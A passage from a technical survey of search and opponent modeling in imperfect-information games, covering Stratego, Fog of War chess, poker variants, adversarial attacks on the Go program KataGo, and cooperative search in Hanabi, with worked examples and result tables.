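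The values depend on fixed predictions. The belief network guesses the hidden pieces as if the opponent had arranged and moved them the way Ataraxos does, and the move network then chooses the opponent's replies. The values therefore describe a game against a copy of Ataraxos, whoever is actually playing, and they don't change as the search considers playing a move more or less often. In poker, a search that trusted such predictions completely could become very exploitable. Ataraxos has the same weakness when it isn't penalized for leaving the move network:

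| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network alone, no search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| No penalty for leaving the magnet | 2,174 |
| Hidden pieces guessed as if the opponent played at random | 2,148 |
| No penalty for leaving the move network | 1,733 |

Using a much worse model of the hidden pieces lowers performance by 70 points, but removing the penalty lowers it by 485 and makes the search far worse than no search. Sokota and colleagues attribute the larger drop to overfitting, in which the search exploits peculiarities of the move network that other opponents don't share.

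### A small step against a fixed prediction

The slip-of-paper game shows why a small change can help where a full best response does harm. If the searcher goes left, it gets 6 when the opponent answers up and 1 when the opponent answers down. If it goes right, it gets 2 for up and 3 for down. Its equilibrium policy goes left one time in six.

Suppose self-play has produced a searcher that goes left only 10% of the time. Up is then the opponent's better answer, and the opponent's copy has come to play up 40% of the time instead of the one third it would play at equilibrium. Against this prediction, left is worth 6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0 and right is worth 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.6. The table applies the Ataraxos formula, without the magnet, to these values for different strengths of the penalty β.

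| Penalty β | Searcher goes left | Average against the predicted opponent | Average against a prepared opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 10% | 2.64 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 14% | 2.66 | 2.57 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.68 | 2.60 |
| 0.1 | 86% | 2.94 | 1.28 |
| 0 (best response) | 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The prediction correctly implies that the searcher should go left more often, but not how much more often. Once the searcher goes left more than a sixth of the time, a prepared opponent switches to down, while the predicted opponent still plays up 40% of the time. A small step moves the searcher's strategy in the right direction without going so far that the prediction becomes badly wrong.

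A small step can also make the searcher's strategy worse. If the searcher already goes left 20% of the time and the prediction is still 40% up, a step with β = 1 raises that 20% to 27% and lowers the searcher's average against a prepared opponent from 2.60 to 2.46. The loss is limited, whereas a best response would again leave the searcher with 1.

### Searching as one more round of training

Sokota and colleagues call a search "update equivalent" to a training algorithm if, in every situation, it plays each action with the same probability that the algorithm's next update would give it. The search calculates the update only for the situation the player is in, but it would apply the same rule in any other. The player therefore follows the policy that one more update to all situations would have produced, and search improves the policy if that update would have. This is why Ataraxos doesn't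 have to calculate what it would do with the other 10^33 arrangements.

With enough playouts, the search matches the update as closely as desired, but that doesn't guarantee that the update improves play. For cooperative games, Sokota and colleagues prove that if all the players make a small enough update of this kind, even without a magnet, the team's expected score can't fall. They have no such proof for competitive games, where each player's update changes what is best for the other and the two policies can cycle.

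The magnet damps these cycles. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues prove in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that in one-shot zero-sum games, two players who update with a fixed magnet approach a stable pair of policies exponentially fast if their steps are small relative to the magnet's strength. But those policies are a compromise between an equilibrium and the magnet. In the slip-of-paper game, with a magnet that plays both moves equally often, the searcher ends up going left 36% of the time when α = 1, with an exploitability of 0.39, and 18% of the time when α = 0.1, with an exploitability of 0.03.

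Ataraxos therefore weakened the magnet gradually during training. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports no known proof that the method converges when the magnet weakens, although Sokota and colleagues found that related versions approached equilibrium in four small games. The existing proof doesn't cover Ataraxos's search either. For a one-shot game with payoffs between −1 and 1, the proof requires a step size, 1/β, of at most α, which is 0.002, but the search uses a step size of 50. Sokota and colleagues argue that a search can take larger steps than training because its value estimates are more accurate and its changes don't affect the network's play elsewhere.

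The direct evidence on exploitability comes from hidden-information versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe on three-by-three boards. Sokota and colleagues added the search to a policy that moved at random, then measured exploitability by training an opponent to beat the combination. On a scale from 0 to 100, the search reduced measured exploitability from 74 to 50 in Hex and from 78 to 50 in tic-tac-toe. However, a random policy is easy to improve, and a network trained with the same kind of update scored 20 and 15 without any search.

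### Twenty games against Pim Niemeijer

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him. He had time to prepare between games, could repeat any tactic that worked, and received a bonus for every win or draw. Another world champion, Vincent de Boer, considered this arrangement a large handicap for the program.

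The series tests exploitability better than a match between two programs that don't adapt to each other, because Niemeijer had good reason to look for any weakness in Ataraxos that a top player could find and use within 20 games. But a program trained to beat Ataraxos could practice against it millions of times, and the result does not set an upper limit on how much such a program could win.

Niemeijer had more practice in Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. He first played 50 games against the Barrage program's network without search, losing 26, winning 21 and drawing 3. He then played 50 against the full program, which added search and arranged its pieces using the same network. Despite his experience, he did worse, losing 31, winning 14 and drawing 5.

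### What Obscuro leaves out

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the enemy king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program built to play the game. In a typical game, about 17,000 positions are consistent with what Obscuro has seen. Those are few enough to store, so the difficulty comes from what each player knows about the other's knowledge.

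Suppose the true position is A. The opponent may think B is possible, and if B were true, Obscuro would have to consider C, and so on. A poker program includes every deal in such a chain, which is at most about 1.6 million pairs of hands in the two-player game. In Fog of War chess, the chain can include more than 10^18 positions. Zhang and Sandholm found two positions, each reached after only two moves per side, that are nine links apart.

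Obscuro samples a few hundred of the positions consistent with its observations. It also keeps the positions that the opponent might consider possible if one of those were the true position, including some that Obscuro can rule out. It cuts the chain there and drops positions further along. It then computes policies for both players using regret, as Libratus did, and adds promising continuations to the tree as it goes. Where the tree stops, the conventional chess engine Stockfish estimates the values as if both players could see the board. Obscuro doesn't model its particular opponent.

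### Unfreezing the program's other policies

Zhang and Sandholm's earlier program, from 2021, cut the chain in a similar way, but for positions that it could rule out and the opponent couldn't, it kept the policy it had calculated on the previous move. Obscuro recalculates its policy for those positions too.

In the two-card betting game, freezing can halve the searcher's average winnings. Suppose the searcher holds the low card, and its previous calculation had it bet only half the time with the high card. If that high-card policy stays frozen, the searcher should bluff only a sixth of the time with the low card, because the opponent would call if it bluffed more. It then averages $0.17 a game. If the search can change both policies, the searcher always bets with the high card, bluffs a third of the time with the low card, and averages $0.33.

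Bluffing works similarly in Fog of War chess. In one game Obscuro played against itself, White captured a defended piece with an unprotected bishop. Black couldn't see White's queen, which might have been guarding the bishop, so recapturing risked losing Black's own queen. The bluff's credibility depends on how often White would make the same capture when the queen really was guarding the bishop. The earlier program fixed that frequency in advance. It also stopped expanding the tree from such positions, so it could find only short bluffs.

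Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the 2021 program, with 834 wins, 33 draws and 133 losses. Unfreezing explains only part of this. Zhang and Sandholm also played Obscuro against versions of itself with one feature removed or replaced:

| Change to the other version | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|
| Policies frozen as in the 2021 program | 58.0% |
| No limit on randomizing among moves | 70.2% |
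| Simple evaluation in place of Stockfish's network | 81.9% |

A version without unfreezing or the limit on randomizing still scored 72.6% against the 2021 program, largely because it used a better method for growing and solving the tree.

The limit on randomizing helped more than unfreezing did, which is surprising in a game where predictable play can be exploited. Obscuro normally plays the most probable move from its calculated policy, and chooses among up to three moves only when the search finds that the policy is safe. The limit keeps temporary fluctuations in the calculation from affecting its play. But neither version in the match was learning from the other's play, so the score doesn't show how well an opponent could exploit the reduced randomness.

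Obscuro also won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human player and lost 4. The player could analyze the first ten games overnight before playing the rest.

### Missing guarantees

Obscuro lacks the guarantee that safe subgame solving gives in poker. The positions it drops may matter to its decision, and Zhang and Sandholm had already found a game in which the earlier, frozen method made a policy worse. They expect such cases to be rare in practice, especially when the policy being improved is poor. Obscuro also has no blueprint for the whole game to compare against, only its calculation from the previous move.

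A safe version of the 2021 method exists, but Zhang and Sandholm decided against it because it keeps the new policy too close to the old one and would prevent Obscuro from finding long bluffs.

They do prove that their method of growing the tree eventually finds an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, given unlimited time. The proof covers only the game the program is solving, which leaves out the positions Obscuro has removed.

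### Many updates instead of one

Ataraxos makes a single update at each decision, which limits how much extra computing time can help. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (August 2026), Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm tested a program that keeps training during the game. The program copies its network, samples situations it might be in, and trains the copy by playing them out until its time for the move is up. Unlike Ataraxos's update, this training also changes how both players behave later in the game.

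Repeated small updates can move a policy as far as one large update, which undoes the benefit of keeping them small. In the slip-of-paper game, ten updates with β = 1 against the same 40% prediction raise the searcher's probability of playing left from 10% to 86%, exactly as one update with β = 0.1 does, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. If the penalty always applies to departures from the original policy, the probability stays near 14% however long the searcher trains. Kubicek and colleagues found the same pattern in two one-shot games. With a magnet that moved along with the policy, training drifted toward an exploitable best response, while a fixed magnet kept the policy close to equilibrium.

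They also prove a limit on the damage. If the magnet is a pair of policies with exploitability ε, and a program solves the whole game with a fixed magnet of strength η, the resulting exploitability is at most

ε + *R* × √(4ε/η)

where *R* is the largest payoff. The limit is loose unless the original policies are already very good. With payoffs up to 1, η = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, it allows exploitability to rise to 0.46. It can also fail if a program solves one part of the game while assuming that the opponent followed the blueprint earlier.

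Kubicek and colleagues' other method brings back the opponent's opt-out from safe subgame solving, using a small temporary network that learns when the opponent would take it. This has the same effect as adding the choice to a game tree, but the program never builds the tree, so the method can handle games too large to list. In theory, the usual safety guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium and the opt-out payoffs are accurate. In small games, the method improved weak blueprints the most, but it slightly increased the exploitability of the strongest ones in two of the three games tested.

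In larger versions of Battleship and the bidding game Goofspiel, all the new methods gained more against the blueprint than a one-step search like Ataraxos's did. Some won over 80% of their Battleship games. Methods that assumed the opponent had followed the blueprint often did better than the opt-out, as unsafe solving often had in poker. However, these opponents played much like the blueprint, and the games were too large to measure exploitability. Kubicek and colleagues didn't test Stratego, so we don't know whether further updates would make Ataraxos stronger or easier to exploit.

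## Best responses to a learned opponent model, and what they risk

Ataraxos stays close to its trained policy in case its prediction of the opponent is wrong. If the prediction is right, it scores fewer points than it could have by moving further from that policy.

In the early 1990s, Hiroyuki Iida and colleagues, and independently David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch, developed search methods that target a particular opponent. Unlike minimax, opponent-model search assumes that the opponent makes the reply its own evaluation function rates highest, then scores the result with the searcher's function. In the two-move game, if the opponent's function overrates the reply "up" after "left", the searcher goes left for 6 points, but risks getting 1 if it is wrong about that function. Later programs for games without hidden information were more cautious. According to *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*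 (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025), some considered only optimal moves and chose among them based on the opponent's likely mistakes.

### Approximate best response

If the searcher has the opponent's complete policy and the opponent can't change it, the opponent is part of the environment, like the shuffle of a deck. Finding a best response is then a one-player problem. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) approached this problem by training AlphaZero's combination of a network and tree search against a single fixed opponent, a method they call approximate best response.

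In games with hidden information, the search samples the opponent's cards with the probabilities implied by the opponent's policy. Suppose the opponent in the two-card betting game bets every high card and a sixth of its low cards, and the exploiter holds the middle card. After a bet, the opponent has the high card six times in seven. Sampling in that proportion gives calling a value of −$1.43 and folding a value of −$1, so the exploiter folds. If the search sampled both cards equally often, calling would have a value of $0 and the exploiter would call. The exploiter also has to choose one action for all the sampled cards, so it can't act as if it knew which card the opponent held.

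Timbers and colleagues wanted to estimate exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation. In Leduc poker, a two-player game with six cards, they tested a network trained with a standard reinforcement learning method. The network lost 0.72 points a game to a near-equilibrium program and 2.23 to their method, approximate best response. The most it could lose to any opponent was 2.39 points a game, more than three times its loss to the near-equilibrium program.

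They also compared approximate best response with the older poker test that Moravčík and colleagues had used on DeepStack. The older test assumes there will be no more betting. In a simplified no-limit hold'em, approximate best response won 99% of what was available from a player that acts at random, and the older test won 65%. The older test did better against a player that always calls, winning 99% to approximate best response's 69%, because its assumption is exactly right against that player.

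Results were mixed against a copy of AlphaZero trained for the experiments. In chess, the exploiter beat an early version but never learned to beat later ones, possibly because it lost every game and had no wins to learn from. In Go, it beat the copy however many simulations the copy ran, though it needed more training when the copy searched more. But it won because the copy passed with the exploiter's dead stones still on the board, and the computer scoring didn't remove them. Human players would have removed them and given the copy the win.

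### The attacks on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. They trained an adversary by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones with more search.

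In its search tree, the adversary chooses its own moves much as AlphaZero does and samples KataGo's moves from KataGo's network. This prediction can stay fixed because KataGo's policy doesn't change in response to the adversary. But the prediction leaves out KataGo's own search, and this weakened the first adversary, which tricked KataGo into passing too early. Against a KataGo that searched only eight positions per move, that adversary won 15% of games with the simple prediction and 88% when it also simulated KataGo's search.

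Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. They trained a second adversary, which exploits a different weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

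| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Second adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already far stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

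KataGo mispredicts its opponent in these games because, like AlphaZero, it expects the opponent to play as it does. Even a search of 10 million positions is far too small to make this mistake harmless. The adversary also mispredicts other programs, because it still expects KataGo's moves. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Yet those programs share KataGo's weakness. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to beat Leela Zero and to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

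### Why the defenses failed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The existing adversary soon won almost no games, but its win rate recovered after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved network. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. In every case, a newly trained adversary found another version of the ring attack.

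| Defense | Positions searched per move | New adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

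Over the nine rounds, KataGo generally learned to beat every adversary it had already faced, as long as it could search a little, but the next adversary then trained against the updated KataGo and learned to beat it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this vulnerability, because a program that plays only opponents that choose moves the way it does is rarely pushed to explore other ways of playing. They propose training against a wider variety of attacks, or letting the defender keep learning during an attack.

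### Opponents who change

Most opponents can change their policy, and a searcher usually has to infer it from past games. The model may be wrong because there were too few games, because the opponent has changed, or because the opponent misled the searcher on purpose. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes an opponent who plays one way at first and then exploits the searcher's response.

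In the slip-of-paper game, the opponent loses nothing by this trick, because up and down do equally well against the searcher's equilibrium policy. Suppose the searcher plays that policy for 100 games while it gathers data, and the opponent answers up half the time. The searcher estimates that left is worth 3.5 and switches to always going left. The opponent then switches to always answering down. If the searcher estimates the opponent's policy from all the games so far, the estimated probability of up takes 50 more games to fall to one third, where left stops looking better. By then the searcher has lost about 83 points compared with equilibrium play.

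A best response can also do badly without any deception. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) modeled seven programs for limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, typically from 5 million hands each. They computed a response to each model and played it against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium one. The response to a weak program called A60 won 2.17 small bets per hand from A60 but lost at least 0.305 per hand to each of the others. Every other response lost to A60, although the near-equilibrium program beat A60 by 0.093 per hand.

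### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called restricted Nash response. The searcher assumes that with probability *p* the opponent follows the model for the whole game, and that otherwise it plays the best response to the searcher's policy. The searcher doesn't know which case it is in. If *m* is the modeled policy, the searcher chooses the policy π that maximizes

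*p* × *u*(π, *m*) + (1 − *p*) × min over σ of *u*(π, σ)

where σ ranges over all the opponent's policies. The first part is a fixed prediction and the second is a responsive one. At *p* = 0 the searcher plays an equilibrium policy, and at *p* = 1 it plays a best response to the model.

For example, take the rock-paper-scissors variant in which wins involving scissors count double, and suppose the model predicts that the opponent always plays rock. The searcher's best policy depends on *p* as follows.

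| Trust in the model, *p* | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average against always rock | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Above 0.8 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 2 |

The middle policy gets 60% of the possible gain with 20% of the exploitability. A searcher that chose randomly between the other two policies, using always-paper 60% of the time, would also gain 0.6, but its exploitability would be 1.2.

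This works only if the free part of the opponent responds to the searcher. If it followed its usual equilibrium policy, all three actions would tie on average against it, and even a 1% weight on the model would make the searcher play paper every time.

Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response does at least as well against the model as any policy that is no more exploitable. In hold'em, they chose *p* for each opponent so that the response's exploitability was about 100 in their simplified version of the game. The table shows winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand for four of the seven programs. The averages cover all eight opponents.

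| Target | Best response against target | Best response, average | Restricted response against target | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |

The restricted responses kept a good part of the gain against their targets and did about as well overall as the near-equilibrium program, which averaged 56.

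The theorem concerns winnings against the model, but the real opponent may play differently. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that with fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising *p* made the response both more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent. A single *p* weights a guess about a rare situation as heavily as a frequency based on thousands of observations. Their alternative uses a separate probability for each information set. In one version, this probability is zero where the searcher has never seen the opponent act and reaches its maximum after ten observations. The resulting policies exploited the opponent only slightly when data were scarce, but they no longer did worse than equilibrium play.

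Restricted Nash response also requires solving the whole game, which is impossible for large games. Earlier search versions assumed the opponent would play perfectly beyond the depth limit, so a search two moves deep couldn't exploit an opponent who always blunders on the third move. Milec and colleagues let the free opponent choose among several policies at the depth limit, much as Pluribus does, while the modeled opponent still follows the model. In poker and Battleship, this more than doubled the gain against opponents whose mistakes came beyond the depth limit.

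### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm (2015) took a different approach for players who meet repeatedly. As Milec and colleagues summarize it, the searcher keeps track of how much it has gained from the opponent's mistakes and never risks more than that. If an opponent gives away $2 by folding an unbeatable hand, the searcher can then play five games with a policy whose exploitability is $0.40 and still expect at least the equilibrium value overall. Money won by luck doesn't count, because an opponent who makes no mistakes will win it back on average.

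In the rock-paper-scissors variant, this method can never start because the equilibrium policy averages 0 against every opponent, even one who always plays rock. The searcher gains nothing from the opponent's mistakes until it takes a risk.

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) allow a small fixed risk from the start. Their program begins with an equilibrium policy and counts how often the opponent takes each action. It models only the differences from equilibrium that the data clearly support, then computes responses for several values of *p*. Before using a response, the program calculates that response's exact exploitability and rejects any response that exceeds a budget. An inaccurate model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't push its expected loss above the budget, even if the opponent knows its policy.

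They tested it on 24 opponents in Leduc poker, with 800 hands per match and a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. By the end of the matches, it was winning an average of 0.21 chips per hand, compared with 1.17 for a best response that knew the opponent's policy. A strategy that played a full best response to the same kind of model half the time and the equilibrium the other half won 0.23, but its exploitability reached 2.04.

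In another test, the opponent played badly until the program started to exploit it, and then switched to a best response. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand over the match, compared with 1.25 without the budget.

The program is slow to find small mistakes spread over many decisions. With a more sensitive test for them, it began exploiting only one of 12 opponents who make such mistakes within 800 hands, and seven within 5,000. The program also needs an exact best response to its own policy, so the method doesn't carry over directly to games as large as full no-limit hold'em.

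Some programs learn to exploit opponents without such a check. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports one that did better than its baseline against every weak opponent tested, both in Leduc and in the three-card game Kuhn poker. In Leduc, it also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium policy. That result doesn't show that the program is hard to exploit, because always playing paper also breaks even against the equilibrium policy in the rock-paper-scissors variant.

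### Failing to identify an unchanging opponent

Even if the opponent never changes, more data may not lead to an accurate model. The searcher can count the opponent's moves in rock-paper-scissors, but in poker it doesn't see the cards of an opponent who folds, so it can't tell which information set to count the fold under. A common solution is to sample a few possible policies before play begins, weight each by how well it explains the games so far, and respond to the weighted average.

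Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, shows that this model need not approach the opponent's true policy, however long they play. One reason is that an average of the samples may be unable to match the true policy. The method can also fail when an average would match it exactly, as he shows with ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the opponent plays each move a third of the time and the searcher has sampled these three policies:

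| Sample | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

Giving the samples equal weight would reproduce the opponent's policy. But if rock, paper and scissors each come up 100 times in 300 games, a sample's weight is proportional to the product of its three move probabilities, raised to the power of 100. Sample 1 gets more than 99.8% of the weight because it fits the data slightly better than the others. The searcher responds by always playing scissors. Its predicted gain is 0.2 points a game, but it averages 0, and anyone who notices can win every game by playing rock.

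Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible policies for the most probable one, given the observations and some initial assumptions. He tested it in Kuhn poker, playing 3,000 hands against each of 100 randomly generated opponents.

| Method | Average winnings per hand at the end |
|---|---|
| Best response to the true policy | $0.576 |
| Ganzfried's method | $0.573 |
| Three methods based on ten sampled policies | $0.537 to $0.557 |
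| The equilibrium policy that does best against each opponent | $0.173 |

The sampling methods cost only a few cents per hand here, and all three won far more than equilibrium play. In a larger game, ten samples would cover much less of the range of possible policies, so the loss could be greater.

Ganzfried proves that his method's model converges to the opponent's true policy if the searcher keeps making observations that together determine that policy. Playing a best response to the current model doesn't guarantee those observations. A searcher that always bets with a king, for example, never sees how the opponent would have responded to a check.

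## Searching with a partner: Hanabi

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, a partner who knows the searcher's policy raises their shared score. In poker, by contrast, an opponent who works out how often a program bluffs can use this against it.

The deck has 50 cards in five colors, numbered 1 to 5. The team builds a stack in each color, starting from the 1, and scores a point for every card it adds, up to 25. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they see everyone's cards but their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared tokens on a hint. A hint names a color or number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. Discarding a card or finishing a stack earns back a token. If the team plays three cards that don't fit, it loses all its points.

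Hints often leave it unclear whether a card is playable. If your partner points to a single card and says it is red, you may play it anyway, reasoning that they wouldn't have mentioned it otherwise. That inference depends on having accurate beliefs about how your partner chooses hints.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much partners convey beyond a hint's literal content. For each card played, they calculated the chance of failure from the visible cards and the literal hints alone. For example, if eight unseen cards fit everything a player knows about a card, and three are playable, the chance of failure is 5/8. In 425 two-player games between people on a Hanabi website, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. The website's community publishes its conventions, so the difference would probably be smaller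 among casual players. A partner who tends to hint playable cards also produces a difference, even without a convention.

### One player searches

*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents SPARTA, a method that starts search from a blueprint that all the players know. In its single-agent version, one player searches and the others always follow the blueprint.

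The searcher keeps a list of the hands it might hold. When its partner acts, it crosses out every hand for which the blueprint would have chosen a different action. On its own turn, it samples hands from the list, tries each legal action, and simulates the rest of the game with every player, including itself, following the blueprint. It then takes the action with the highest average score.

The partner interprets every move as a blueprint move, even when the searcher has departed from the blueprint. The searcher's playouts account for this because the simulated partner makes the same mistake. If an unusual hint would lead the partner to play the wrong card, the playouts include the lost life. The searcher's fixed model of the partner is correct because the partner follows the blueprint whatever the searcher does.

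Search can't lower the team's expected score, apart from errors in the estimates. The searcher could always take the blueprint's action, so it departs only when another action scores more, on average, with everyone following the blueprint afterwards. Departing again on a later turn can only add to the gain. Lerer and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

2*T*Δ|*A*| / √*N*

where *T* is the maximum number of turns, Δ is the range of possible scores, |*A*| is the number of actions and *N* is the number of playouts per decision. This limit approaches zero as *N* grows, but it is very loose. With 60 turns, 25 points, 20 actions and 10,000 playouts, it allows a loss of 600 points in a game worth 25. The guarantee also requires the searcher to know its partner's policy exactly.

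### When both players search on their own

Suppose Ben holds a card that is equally likely to be needed or useless, and Ann can see which. The blueprint has Ann hint at a needed card and make some other move if the card is useless. Ben plays the card after a hint and keeps it otherwise. The team's points are:

| | Ann hints, Ben plays the card | Ann makes another move, Ben keeps the card | Ann makes another move, Ben discards the card |
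|---|---|---|---|
| Card is needed | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Card is useless | 0 | 2 | 3 |

If only Ann searches, she finds that she can wait to hint at a needed card because Ben will keep it. She can use the turn for something else, so the team scores 3 instead of 2. If only Ben searches, he reasons that Ann would have hinted at his card if it were needed. When she doesn't, he discards it, and the team again scores 3 instead of 2.

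If both search, Ann skips the hint because she expects Ben to keep the card, and Ben throws it away because he expects Ann to have hinted.

| Who searches | Needed card | Useless card | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann only | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Ben only | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Both, independently | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Each of them has a correct model of the blueprint, but neither partner is following it any more.

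Lerer and colleagues found the same problem in the full game. A searching player sometimes made a move that the blueprint would not have made with any possible hand, which left the partner's list empty. They therefore had each player allow for some chance that the other would depart from the blueprint. Their blueprint here was SmartBot, a handwritten program that averages 22.99 points alone and 24.21 when one player searches. When both players searched independently, the average fell to about 14. It recovered to as much as 24.18 when the players departed from the blueprint only if they expected to gain at least 0.2 points, but no setting beat a single searcher.

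### Reproducing a partner's search

In SPARTA's multi-agent version, the players agree in advance on the search procedure as well as the blueprint. After Ann moves, Ben runs her search for every hand she might see him holding and rules out the hands for which it gives a different move. In the example, he finds that Ann would have skipped the hint whichever of the two cards he held, so he learns nothing about his card from her move. Keeping the card is then worth 2.5 on average and discarding it 1.5, so he keeps it.

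Ben has to use the same random seed as Ann, or his copy of her search might choose a different move. The players share the seed on purpose here, whereas in the slip-of-paper game the searcher lost points to an opponent who had its seed. Ann also has to run the search for hands that she can see Ben doesn't hold, because later searches depend on both players agreeing about what she would have done.

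Early in a two-player game, Ben might have nearly 10 million possible hands. The players therefore agree on a maximum number of hands for which they will reproduce a search. If there are more, Ann can keep searching, but Ben follows the blueprint until hints and plays have ruled enough of them out. With a limit of 10,000 hands, the team could search on 86% of turns, compared with 50% when only one player searches, but this took about a thousand times as many playouts per game.

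The table gives average scores in two-player games, with the share of perfect games in brackets. The joint searches used a limit of 2,000 hands.

| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both reproduce each other's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| DQN, trained by self-play | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
| SAD, the best earlier program | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

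Most of the gain came from the first searcher. Small differences near the maximum score still matter, since the last 0.08 points for SAD added more than four perfect games per hundred.

Lerer and colleagues also trained a network to imitate single-agent search on top of SmartBot, so that both players could use the improved policy as a new blueprint without searching. The network averaged 23.32 points, and letting one player search on top of it raised the average to 24.37. Repeating the process might improve the policy further, though they note that it isn't guaranteed to reach the best one.

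### Smaller departures from the blueprint

Reproducing a search is unnecessary if each player's departures are small enough. In the example, suppose Ann skips the hint for a needed card with probability *x*, and Ben independently discards an unhinted card with the same probability. The average score is then

2 + *x* − 1.5*x*²

The gain grows in proportion to *x*, while the damage from both players departing from the blueprint at once grows with the square of *x*. The team averages 2.09 at *x* = 0.1 and reaches its highest average, 2.17, at *x* = 1/3. Above *x* = 2/3, the team does worse than with the blueprint.

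The search that Sokota and colleagues developed from update equivalence applies this idea by penalizing departures from the blueprint. Every player searches while assuming that the others don't. In two-player Hanabi, this method averaged 24.62 points and took about 2 seconds per move, while multi-agent SPARTA averaged 24.61 points and took 450 seconds. The two methods started from different blueprints of nearly equal strength.

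They also tested a version with seven cards per player and only four hint tokens, which has too many possible hands for multi-agent SPARTA to list. The new method raised the average score from 23.66 to 24.28, while the best earlier search they tested reached 24.18. Larger steps helped only until the players' behavior differed so much from the blueprint that their beliefs about the hidden cards became unreliable.

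Ataraxos, which makes one limited update to its trained policy at each decision, now has the best results of any learned Hanabi program. Sokota and colleagues played 10,000 games for each number of players and searchers.

| Players | Nobody searches | One searches | Everyone searches | Perfect games when everyone searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.454 | 24.614 | 24.654 | 77.5% |
| 3 | 24.612 | 24.780 | 24.863 | 89.9% |
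| 4 | 24.466 | 24.683 | 24.852 | 88.4% |
| 5 | 23.485 | 24.008 | 24.410 | 58.1% |

Each additional searcher raised the average score, whereas adding searchers lowered it when SPARTA players searched independently without a threshold. In five-player games, 26.8% were perfect without search, and search more than doubled that share.

Handwritten programs still score higher with four or five players. They use "hat-coding", in which each hint encodes an instruction for every other player, using arithmetic the team has agreed on beforehand. The hint's literal meaning hardly matters, so a teammate who didn't know the code would find the hints nearly useless. Lerer and colleagues had already reached 24.96 with four players and 24.94 with five by having one player search on top of such a program. They consider hat-coding somewhat against the spirit of the game.

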